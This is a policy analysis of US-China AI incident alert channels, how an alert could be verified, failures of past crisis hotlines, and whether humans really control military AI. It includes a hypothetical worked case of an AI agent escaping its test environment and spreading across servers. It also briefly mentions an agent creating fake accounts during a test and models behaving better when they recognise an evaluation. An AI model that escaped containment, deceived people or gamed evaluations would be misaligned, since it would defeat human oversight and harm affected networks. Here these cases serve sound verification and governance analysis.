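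Of these fields, biological weapons are most like AI in how little outsiders can see. The dangerous work can take place inside an ordinary-looking building, much of it has legitimate uses, and an accident may leave no trace abroad. An AI agreement based only on annual declarations would therefore have much the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Depositing hashes of agents' logs with an outside body would reduce that weakness, but investigators would still need the developer or its government to hand over the logs themselves.

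## Alert channels between governments for AI incidents

Two governments can agree to warn each other about AI failures without waiting for a treaty or an international body. The United States and China did so in September 2026, but they have said almost nothing publicly about how the warnings would work.

### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Within weeks, Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) called for a direct line between the two governments. They then held no official AI talks for more than two years, which an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, calls "remarkable". They agreed to start a new dialogue when President Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20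 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls.

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account in full.

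"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the channel covers only those. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. Outsiders can't tell whether China agreed to the term and then left it out, or never agreed to it.

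Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which covered the speech for China's state news agency, mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

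Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks. This Chinese summary doesn't mention the channel either, but it gives AI only one sentence, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing has lost interest. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same gathering. He could still support the channel, because exchanging warnings doesn't restrict developers. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

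### The parts of an alert channel

A working channel has at least seven parts. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public materials didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The September texts and Bessent's speech don't specify most of the other parts either.

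| Part | What the governments have to settle | What the September texts and Bessent's speech contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents require an alert | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Sender | Who may send an alert, and who is on duty to receive it | Nothing |
| Message | What an alert must include, and how soon | "Promptly", with no limit in hours |
| Authentication | How the recipient knows that the alert is genuine | Nothing |
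| Confirmation | How the sender knows that the right people have read it | Nothing |
| Response | What the recipient must do and may ask | Nothing, including any right to ask questions |
| Closure | Who can declare the incident over, and on what evidence | Nothing |

The two governments may have settled some of these points in private. They would have good reason to keep authentication procedures secret, but less reason to hide the alert threshold, which other countries could use to judge whether an alert should have gone out.

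The threshold for sending an alert is likely to cause trouble if each government relies on its own rules. Suppose an agent opens a route out of its test environment, and engineers close it before the agent uses it. The American agencies' definition of a control incident would cover this, but China's cybersecurity measures, which concern damage to networks and data, probably wouldn't. The United States might send dozens of alerts a year and China none, with both following their own rules. American officials might then suspect concealment, and Chinese officials might conclude that American developers had lost control of their models.

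According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. He warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the dialogue create a way to define urgent safety concerns.

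Bessent described a way for countries to report failures of their own models, but a country may not know about every failure. For example, if criminals in a third country run a Chinese open-weight model and it attacks American companies, China may know nothing about it. A Chinese victim of an American agent might also want to ask Washington whose agent it was, and Bessent didn't mention such questions.

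At minimum, both the sender and the recipient need someone on duty. The nuclear notification convention requires a contact point that is available at all hours, while OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a general public inbox. The people on duty also need the right training. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing diplomatic and military channels lack the expertise to assess an AI incident's significance and avoid misinterpretation, and may be too slow.

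Governments can authenticate and confirm alerts with ordinary methods. The sender can add a digital signature, and the recipient can call back on a number agreed in advance and read out the main facts. A signature proves who sent the message, but not that the message is true. The callback matters more now that AI agents can create convincing fake accounts, as one did during the British institute's test in July 2026.

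When to close an incident is the hardest part to agree on, because a government benefits if others believe that its agent is contained, whether or not it is. The two sides could agree in advance that an incident stays open until, for example, both have searched their networks for two weeks without finding new activity, so that neither can close it just by announcing that it is over.

### A worked alert

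Suppose country A sends country B a message at 2 a.m. on a Monday, reporting that an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment on Saturday and is spreading through a flaw in a common file-transfer program. A lists the addresses of 40 servers in B that the agent entered. It also supplies the hash of a file that the agent leaves on each server, so that B can recognise the file. A adds that the escape was an accident and that the agent is no longer running on the company's own machines.

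B can examine the computers relevant to the flaw, the addresses and the file, but not those relevant to the cause of the escape or the state of the company's machines.

| Time | What B can check alone | What needs A's help |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Whether A sent the message; whether the file is on some of the listed servers | Which model the agent uses, and what task it had |
| One day | Whether the flaw is real and a repair works; whether the file is on other servers; where the agent sends its requests | Whether the company can cut the agent off from its model |
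| One week | When the agent arrived, and much of what it copied or changed; roughly how many infected servers nobody has found | Whether copies remain in A; who gave the agent its instructions; whether the escape was an accident |

B may be able to expose an invented alert within an hour. If B examines 15 of the listed servers and finds the file on 12, something has been moving through its networks. That finding doesn't confirm A's explanation, because A's intelligence service could have put the files there itself.

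By the end of the first day, B may know whether A can stop the agent. An agent on an ordinary server usually has to send requests to a model elsewhere, because frontier models need specialised chips that most such servers lack. B can look for these requests in its network traffic. If they lead to A's company, B can ask A to refuse them from an agreed time, say 6 p.m., and watch whether the agent stops. If it continues, it must have another copy of the model. If it stops, A evidently has some control over it. But A would have the same control if it had sent the agent deliberately, so B learns that A can help but can't infer A's intentions.

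B can also check how complete A's list is by searching without it. Suppose B finds 30 infected servers within a week, and 24 of them are among the 40 on A's list. The list therefore includes 80 per cent of the servers B found. If it also includes 80 per cent of all the infected servers in B, there are about 50 in total. The two countries have identified 46 between them, so about four remain unidentified. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate will be too low if the agent hides on some servers in a way that defeats both searches.

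B cannot determine from its own servers whether copies remain in A. It would need the company's logs, and preferably a preserved copy of the model so that investigators could replay the escape.

### The cost of being wrong

B doesn't have to accept or reject the whole alert. It can decide separately about each possible action, according to how much that action would cost if the alert were false. Let *F* be that cost, *M* the loss from ignoring a true alert, and *p* the probability that the alert is true. If acting prevents the loss completely, B should act when

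*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that ignoring a true alert would do 50 units of harm. Searching servers for the file in response to a false alert would do 1 unit, so a search is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 2 per cent chance of being true. Disconnecting thousands of servers over a false alert would do 40 units, so B should be at least 44 per cent confident before doing so. Even a government that gave the alert only a 5 per cent chance should therefore start searching at once, then use the results to decide whether to disconnect servers.

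Believing a misleading alert can do more harm than wasting an engineer's time. A hostile government could list the servers of an exiled newspaper and hope that the recipient shuts them down. It could watch which of the listed servers go offline to learn which networks the recipient can monitor. It could also report a deliberate intrusion as an accident just before the victim discovered it. The recipient can limit these risks by quietly examining the listed servers before disconnecting any, and by not telling the sender exactly what it found.

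If B ignores a true alert, the agent keeps spreading and may destroy evidence. B may also discover the intrusion later, take it for an attack, and retaliate. Governments have ignored true warnings before. In 1950 China indirectly warned that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington didn't ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, and the results were "calamitous", according to War on the Rocks.

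The same arithmetic applies when A later announces that the agent is gone. If another week of searching causes a loss of 1 unit and stopping too early causes a loss of 50, B should keep searching until the chance that the agent remains is below about 2 per cent. In the earlier example, when engineers checked the servers an agent had used, a successful check still left a 17 per cent chance that the agent wasn't contained. B should therefore require much stronger evidence to accept an all-clear than to act on a warning.

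### How earlier crisis lines performed

The United States and China have several emergency lines, including the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Calls have often failed when relations were tense.

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| Mid-air collision near Hainan Island, 2001 | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
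| Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship, March 2009 | Nobody picked up; officials talked about 24 hours later |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the link dormant, and the US defence secretary couldn't reach his counterpart |

The account of 2009 comes from Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, who told Fortune (2023), "No one answered. It just rang." *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes the hotline failures and the two periods when the military link was dormant, and says that a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice. Fortune describes the 48 hours as the time the other side has to respond, and says that nothing prevents senior officials from talking sooner.

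Such delays would matter a great deal if an agent were spreading. If the 40 infected servers in the worked example doubled every six hours, there would be 640 after 24 hours and more than 10,000 after 48.

These accounts come mostly from American officials and analysts, who chose the failures because they were alarming. The accounts don't count the calls that China answered, so they can't give a failure rate. But War on the Rocks also concludes that Beijing rarely uses the lines in a crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times.

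RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the US and Chinese governments think about crisis communication differently, which was probably a bigger problem than the telephones themselves. Washington sees such communication as a way to prevent escalation, so it considers a line most useful when relations are worst. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry justified refusing the call by saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

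An AI alert is likely to arrive when relations are tense, because the country sending it is usually the one whose agent caused the trouble and the country receiving it is the injured party, as China was in 1999. A minister who has just learned that American AI agents are inside Chinese hospitals may not want to take an American call. A written alert between technical staff would work better, because engineers could start searching for the file before any politician decides whether to reply. Frequent test messages would reveal a faulty line or an unstaffed office, but not whether officials would be allowed to answer in a real dispute.

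### Whether to talk first or verify first

Supporters of an alert channel between Washington and Beijing think the two governments should begin with simple exchanges and work towards verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. The institute's earlier *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China to discuss the loss of control over AI and calls for collaboration on that risk.

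In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, proposes starting with information sharing that demands little of either side and moving on to technical cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

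The maritime talks are a better precedent for regular meetings than for an emergency line. The two countries have kept up scheduled discussions, but their crisis calls have often gone unanswered. They could combine an emergency line with regular meetings by using each meeting to review recent alerts. The recipient would report which details had turned out to be correct, and the sender would explain any that hadn't.

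Those reviews would gradually give each government a record to judge the other by. If 20 alerts in a row proved accurate, the recipient could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of such alerts were false. Such a record would be useful evidence about routine alerts, but a government that had reported 20 minor incidents truthfully could still lie about a serious one.

The main danger of an unverified channel is that officials rely on it too much. Ministers may take silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong, when the other government may not know about an incident or may have chosen not to report it. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so even an honest American government might have had nothing to report during that time. Ministers might also spend less on monitoring their own networks because they expect a warning.

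*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits on American developers. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also started with talks. But checks on incident reports are separate from limits on developers. A right to see the logs of an escaped agent, for example, wouldn't restrict which models anyone could build. If American negotiators refused both, reports sent through the channel would remain unverified indefinitely.

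The governments could open the channel immediately for warnings, since the recipient can test the details. They could also agree that an incident remains open until the sender has supplied evidence that it is contained.

### What each side doubts

American officials have little public information to judge Chinese disclosures by. Concordia, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year, according to a column in Jewish World Review. SemiAnalysis found matched results for just 31 of 857 releases. The two findings are compatible because a developer counts among Concordia's five even if it published results for only one model. Neither figure measures incident reporting. A developer that publishes no test scores could still tell its government about every escape, but outsiders would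 have no record from which to predict that it would.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to question American warnings. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American centre that evaluates Chinese models is also tasked with helping the United States dominate international standards. If American officials warned that attackers were using GLM-5.3 and asked China to restrict its successors, the warning might be accurate, but the restrictions would also help American companies that compete with Z.ai.

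Chinese engineers could at least check a warning about GLM-5.3, but they could not check one about a closed American model. American engineers have the same problem with unreleased Chinese models.

The 2026 incidents that became public mainly involved American developers' models, which can reinforce both sets of doubts. An American official might infer that Chinese companies are hiding similar failures, while a Chinese official might infer that American companies are careless. The evidence doesn't show which is right, because a Chinese developer with as many failures but less outside scrutiny would appear to have a better record.

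A fair test would measure both governments on how soon their officials knew of an incident, how soon they told the victim's country, and how many of the details they gave proved correct. The American side would score badly for speed in the Medicare case, even though OpenAI caused the delay. China would have no score until one of its own incidents became public, and the lack of a score would not mean it had done well.

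Some Chinese analysts nevertheless see value in the new arrangements. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

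### Arrangements with more countries

A channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have helped Australia, and it wouldn't help any other third country where an escaped agent turns up. Connecting every pair of governments separately would be impractical, since 22 governments would need 231 lines. With a shared hub, they would need only 22. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on nuclear notifications in roughly this way. But an alert describing an unrepaired flaw would then reach many more people, any of whom might leak it to attackers. The hub could send the addresses and the file hash to everyone and reserve the details of the flaw for those who can repair it.

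Incident reporting is voluntary in Singapore's pilot. Voluntary reports can be checked against victims' logs if the organisers share them, but they can't show how many incidents went unreported.

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement. Outsiders can check the signatories' later conduct against such a statement only where its wording is specific. After an incident became public, for example, they could easily check whether a government had kept a promise to warn an affected country within 24 hours, whereas almost any conduct would be compatible with a promise to cooperate closely.

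Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is more ambitious. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Independent checks could give outsiders evidence that neither a bilateral alert nor a voluntary report provides, such as a developer's logs. How much the checks could verify would depend on who chose the checkers and whether a government could turn them away. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover the two countries with the most advanced models. But it would need the support of the American president, who had rejected global AI regulation 11 days before Burnham's announcement.

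## Claims that humans control military AI

The alert channel between the United States and China is for failures that one government chooses to report. The two governments have also promised that people will stay in charge of military AI, but the organisations involved keep their systems secret and don't admit foreign testers.

The US and Chinese militaries are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran (Baptista and Chen, *US, China security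 experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

### What governments have promised

| Statement | Operative words or principle | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both leaders |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | Bessent's account; China's summary of the meeting doesn't mention it |
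| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" | The United States and more than 50 other countries, but not China |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit, February 2026 | Humans remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons | 35 countries, but neither the United States nor China |

The 2024 statement is the clearest, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. If AI software wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president personally ordered retaliation, the country would have kept its word. Baptista and Chen cite Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees the statement as an important point of agreement even though both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

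Bessent described the 2026 understanding in several ways during one television interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He then said that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before a major operation is launched. The first version would require human involvement even in a single drone strike, while under the last version a person could launch an operation and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets.

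The United States led the Political Declaration, which isn't legally binding. Its supporters agree to train the people who use military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed that year's outcome. Those 35 agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where national security allows, so each government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

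Governments also mean different things by human control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. These include having no human intervention throughout the mission and being impossible to stop once started. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon with a working off switch would be allowed.

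Both governments could therefore claim human control over a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

### Why human control is hard to observe

The American Patriot air-defence system can run in several modes. In one, an operator must approve each launch. In another, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the operator intervenes. A satellite image of the launcher does not show which mode is in use.

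A software update can also change how much autonomy a weapon has. The same camera and chip that identify a tank for a drone's operator could let the drone attack the tank without the operator's permission. An inspector who saw the drone wait for permission couldn't be sure that it would still wait the next day.

Even a person who approves a launch may have little control over it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile designed to destroy radars, and the American operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the operators' training had taught them to trust it. The operators had the authority to hold fire, but they had little basis for doing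 so.

A similar dispute arose over Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted anonymous intelligence officers who said staff had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military said its analysts examine targets independently. Both accounts include a human reviewer, but they differ on whether the reviewer made a real judgement.

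Human control is effective only if the officer has enough time to decide, evidence besides the machine's recommendation, and permission to refuse, and if a refusal stops the weapon. An observer in the command room could see that an officer was present but would have to infer most of the rest. If the officer approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, the system might be excellent, or the officer might have stopped reading them. If independent reviewers later found that 20 of those recommendations had been obviously wrong, it would be much more likely that the officer had stopped reading.

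### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an AI error. The original story, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), dates the episode to that spring, during the war with Iran. Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting gives this sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
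2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The report circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and halted the operation.

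CNN's account relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode, two of whom said personnel were preparing to board. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. It also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

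The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately answer a request for comment. Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the episode in this coverage. The later articles repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

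One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", though a similar dispute in 1993 ended peacefully. The United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship spent weeks in and around the Gulf, Saudi inspectors and American advisers searched it and found none. The United States refused to apologise. The search settled what was on board, but China couldn't tell from it whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or wanted a pretext. An armed boarding during a war in 2026 would have been more dangerous than that search.

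#### What the human check achieved

If CNN's sources are right, people prevented an AI error from causing an international incident. But people were also involved at every earlier stage, when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, other staff accepted the report, and commanders sent aircraft. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States would still have kept the promise that Bessent described in November, because humans would have launched the operation.

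The report's familiar format apparently made the error harder to notice. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of errors. If both examine the original evidence independently, 4 per cent of errors get past them. If the second reviewer sees only a polished summary that the first has approved, and so catches nothing more, 20 per cent get through.

It also matters why the officials took a closer look. If a rule required it, the United States has a safeguard that should work again, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, so the officials may well have caught this one by luck.

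#### What China could have known

The ship's crew may have noticed the aircraft, but military aircraft are common in a war zone, and seeing one wouldn't have revealed the reason for the flight. The public reporting gives no sign that Washington told Beijing about the error. *Global Times* covered the episode at least three months after it happened, taking its facts from a CNN story published two days earlier. This is consistent with Beijing learning of the episode from the press, but a newspaper article doesn't show what Chinese intelligence knew.

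The new civilian incident channel might not have changed this, because a chatbot's wrong answer to an analyst's question doesn't meet the American agencies' definition of a control incident.

Rivals can't easily count the wrongful operations that a military's officers stop. Suppose that, over a decade, false AI-assisted intelligence leads one military to prepare 20 operations and another to prepare two. Officers stop 19 of the first military's operations and one of the second's. Rivals would see one wrongful operation from each, although the first military caught 95 per cent of its errors and the second only 50 per cent.

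### What outsiders could check

The easiest evidence to obtain is published doctrine, meaning the rules that a military says it follows. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, lets the deputy defence secretary waive most of its requirements for urgent military need. A foreign government can't tell from the text whether anyone has signed such a waiver. Doctrine is still useful, because a leaked order or a whistleblower's account can show that a military broke its own rules.

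Legal weapons reviews are a second kind of evidence. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. China has joined, and although the United States hasn't, Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. Neither country has to publish the results. A government could at least disclose which categories of system it reviews, who can reject a system, and which software changes require a new review.

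A favourable review would still show only that soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, not that they judge each recommendation carefully. Reviews may also miss important software. The chatbot in the ship case produced an intelligence report, so lawyers might not have considered it a weapon.

A military could also demonstrate human control in a test. For example, it could secretly add 50 false targets to a crew's routine training and count how many the crew rejected. The secrecy matters because a crew that knew about the test could behave better than usual, as an AI model can when it recognises an evaluation. If the crew rejected 45, its true detection rate in such conditions would probably be between 78 and 97 per cent. Foreign observers should choose the crew and the scenarios so that the military cannot rehearse with its best people.

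This kind of demonstration could disprove a claim that the crew can't control the system, but it couldn't show that the military uses the same mode, software and staffing in war. A rival would also learn which false targets fool the crew, so governments may be willing only to hold such tests with allies, or to have their own inspectors run them and publish the overall results.

Records can provide the best evidence after an incident. If officers approved recommendations every two seconds, they can't have examined them properly. A 40-second wait is weaker evidence that an officer did examine a recommendation, since the officer may have been doing something else. Investigators would also want to know which original evidence the officer opened, what the software displayed and how often the officer had rejected earlier recommendations.

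Investigators could use hashes held by an outside body to check whether anyone had altered these records, but they would still need the records themselves, which a government might have good reasons to withhold. In the ship case, a full log would have shown China that the United States was intercepting signals related to the ship, and possibly how.

Britain could investigate the Tornado's loss thoroughly because the jet was British and the Americans who fired on it were allies. China would have had much less access if American forces had boarded its ship. It would have been so unlikely to detect a false claim of human control that the penalties in the inspection game could do little to deter one.

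### Rules for what machines do in public

Governments could instead agree on rules for conduct that the other side can see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems in their 2021 report *AI and International Stability*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They modelled the proposal on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

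During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies promised to:

- stay out of each other's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance;
- use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together;
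- refrain from simulated attacks on each other's ships;
- give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft;
- exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

The agreement didn't limit how many ships either navy could have or what weapons they carried. It also needed no inspectors, because a captain whose ship had a near collision had witnessed it. Both navies could bring photographs and radar records to the annual meeting. Serious incidents became less common, although relations between the two countries were also improving at the time.

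A similar agreement could require an uncrewed ship to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships and to signal before turning towards one. If it came within 200 metres, both sides' radars would record a violation. The ship's owner would be responsible whether an officer had steered it there, its software had failed or an admiral had ordered a provocation. The foreign navy wouldn't have to establish the cause, which is the hardest part of attribution. The rule would still apply after a software update or a change of mode.

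The analogy with the 1972 agreement is weaker in other ways. Captains in 1972 could use judgement when a rule didn't fit the situation, whereas an autonomous ship depends on how its engineers translated the rule into code. Captains also had a personal reason to avoid collisions, because they and their crews could die. A government that risks only an inexpensive uncrewed boat may tolerate more dangerous behaviour.

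Conduct rules also work only where both sides can observe the conduct. They suit ships, aircraft and perhaps satellites, but not AI software that interprets intelligence. An autonomous incidents agreement could have set rules for how American forces approached the Chinese ship in 2026, but it couldn't have stopped a chatbot from generating the false information that led them to approach it.

### The proposal for a military AI hotline

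Researchers from both countries have proposed measures for faster-moving emergencies. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a dialogue on AI and national security. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang, published recommendations in September 2026. Baptista and Chen report that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

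Sisson argues that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. A victim might be able to tell that an intrusion reached such a system, but not whether a human authorised it. A ban on all attacks on those systems would be easier to verify than a rule about who may start one, but governments would be less likely to accept it.

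Jiang also recommends a dedicated hotline between the two militaries for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before its rival treated it as deliberate.

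Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is much use, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the 2023 balloon incident. She explains that Chinese officers won't communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". In the researchers' scenarios, leaders could have only minutes.

Leaders could partly solve this problem by authorising a few standard messages in advance. Duty officers could then report that they had received an alert, were investigating or had ordered a system to stop. The last message would be the most valuable, because the other side might be able to see the system stop. A claim that nobody had ordered the attack would be much harder to check.

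The two governments would also have to decide who answers. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. The crisis-communication memorandum that the two militaries agreed to sign in September could settle who answers a military line, but ABC News describes China's one-page statement about the summit as light on details.

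### The objections

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures and notes that they include no enforcement or verification. That makes them easier to accept, but critics can argue that they carry their own risks.

Disclosures about military AI can reveal weaknesses. If a military admits that reflections from the sea caused its drone to misidentify a target, a rival may try to cause the same mistake deliberately. Rivals can also exploit predictable rules. A rival that knew an uncrewed ship would always turn away at 500 metres could repeatedly approach it to drive it out of an area.

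This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the first message. The sender can say which system caused the incident, where it is and whether it has stopped, without explaining the fault. The victim will already know much of this from its own sensors. Rules for distances and signals would still reveal some information, but navies accepted a similar loss of secrecy in 1972 because collisions were worse.

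Another objection is that a procedure for handling accidents may make risky weapons seem acceptable. Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons could reasonably fear that governments will offer a hotline instead. A military might also deploy an unreliable system sooner if it expected a phone call to limit the damage. It might even describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The 1972 agreement gives this worry some support, since both navies went on building warships and sending them near each other.

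Refusing to set up a hotline wouldn't remove the weapons, and both militaries already use AI. Governments could reduce the risk of legitimising the weapons by stating in the agreement that notification neither makes a weapon lawful nor excuses the damage it causes. They could also require the sender to stop using the system until it had investigated. This would discourage false reports of a malfunction, because the sender would lose the use of the system in the meantime, but the other side would need some way to recognise the system if the sender used it again.
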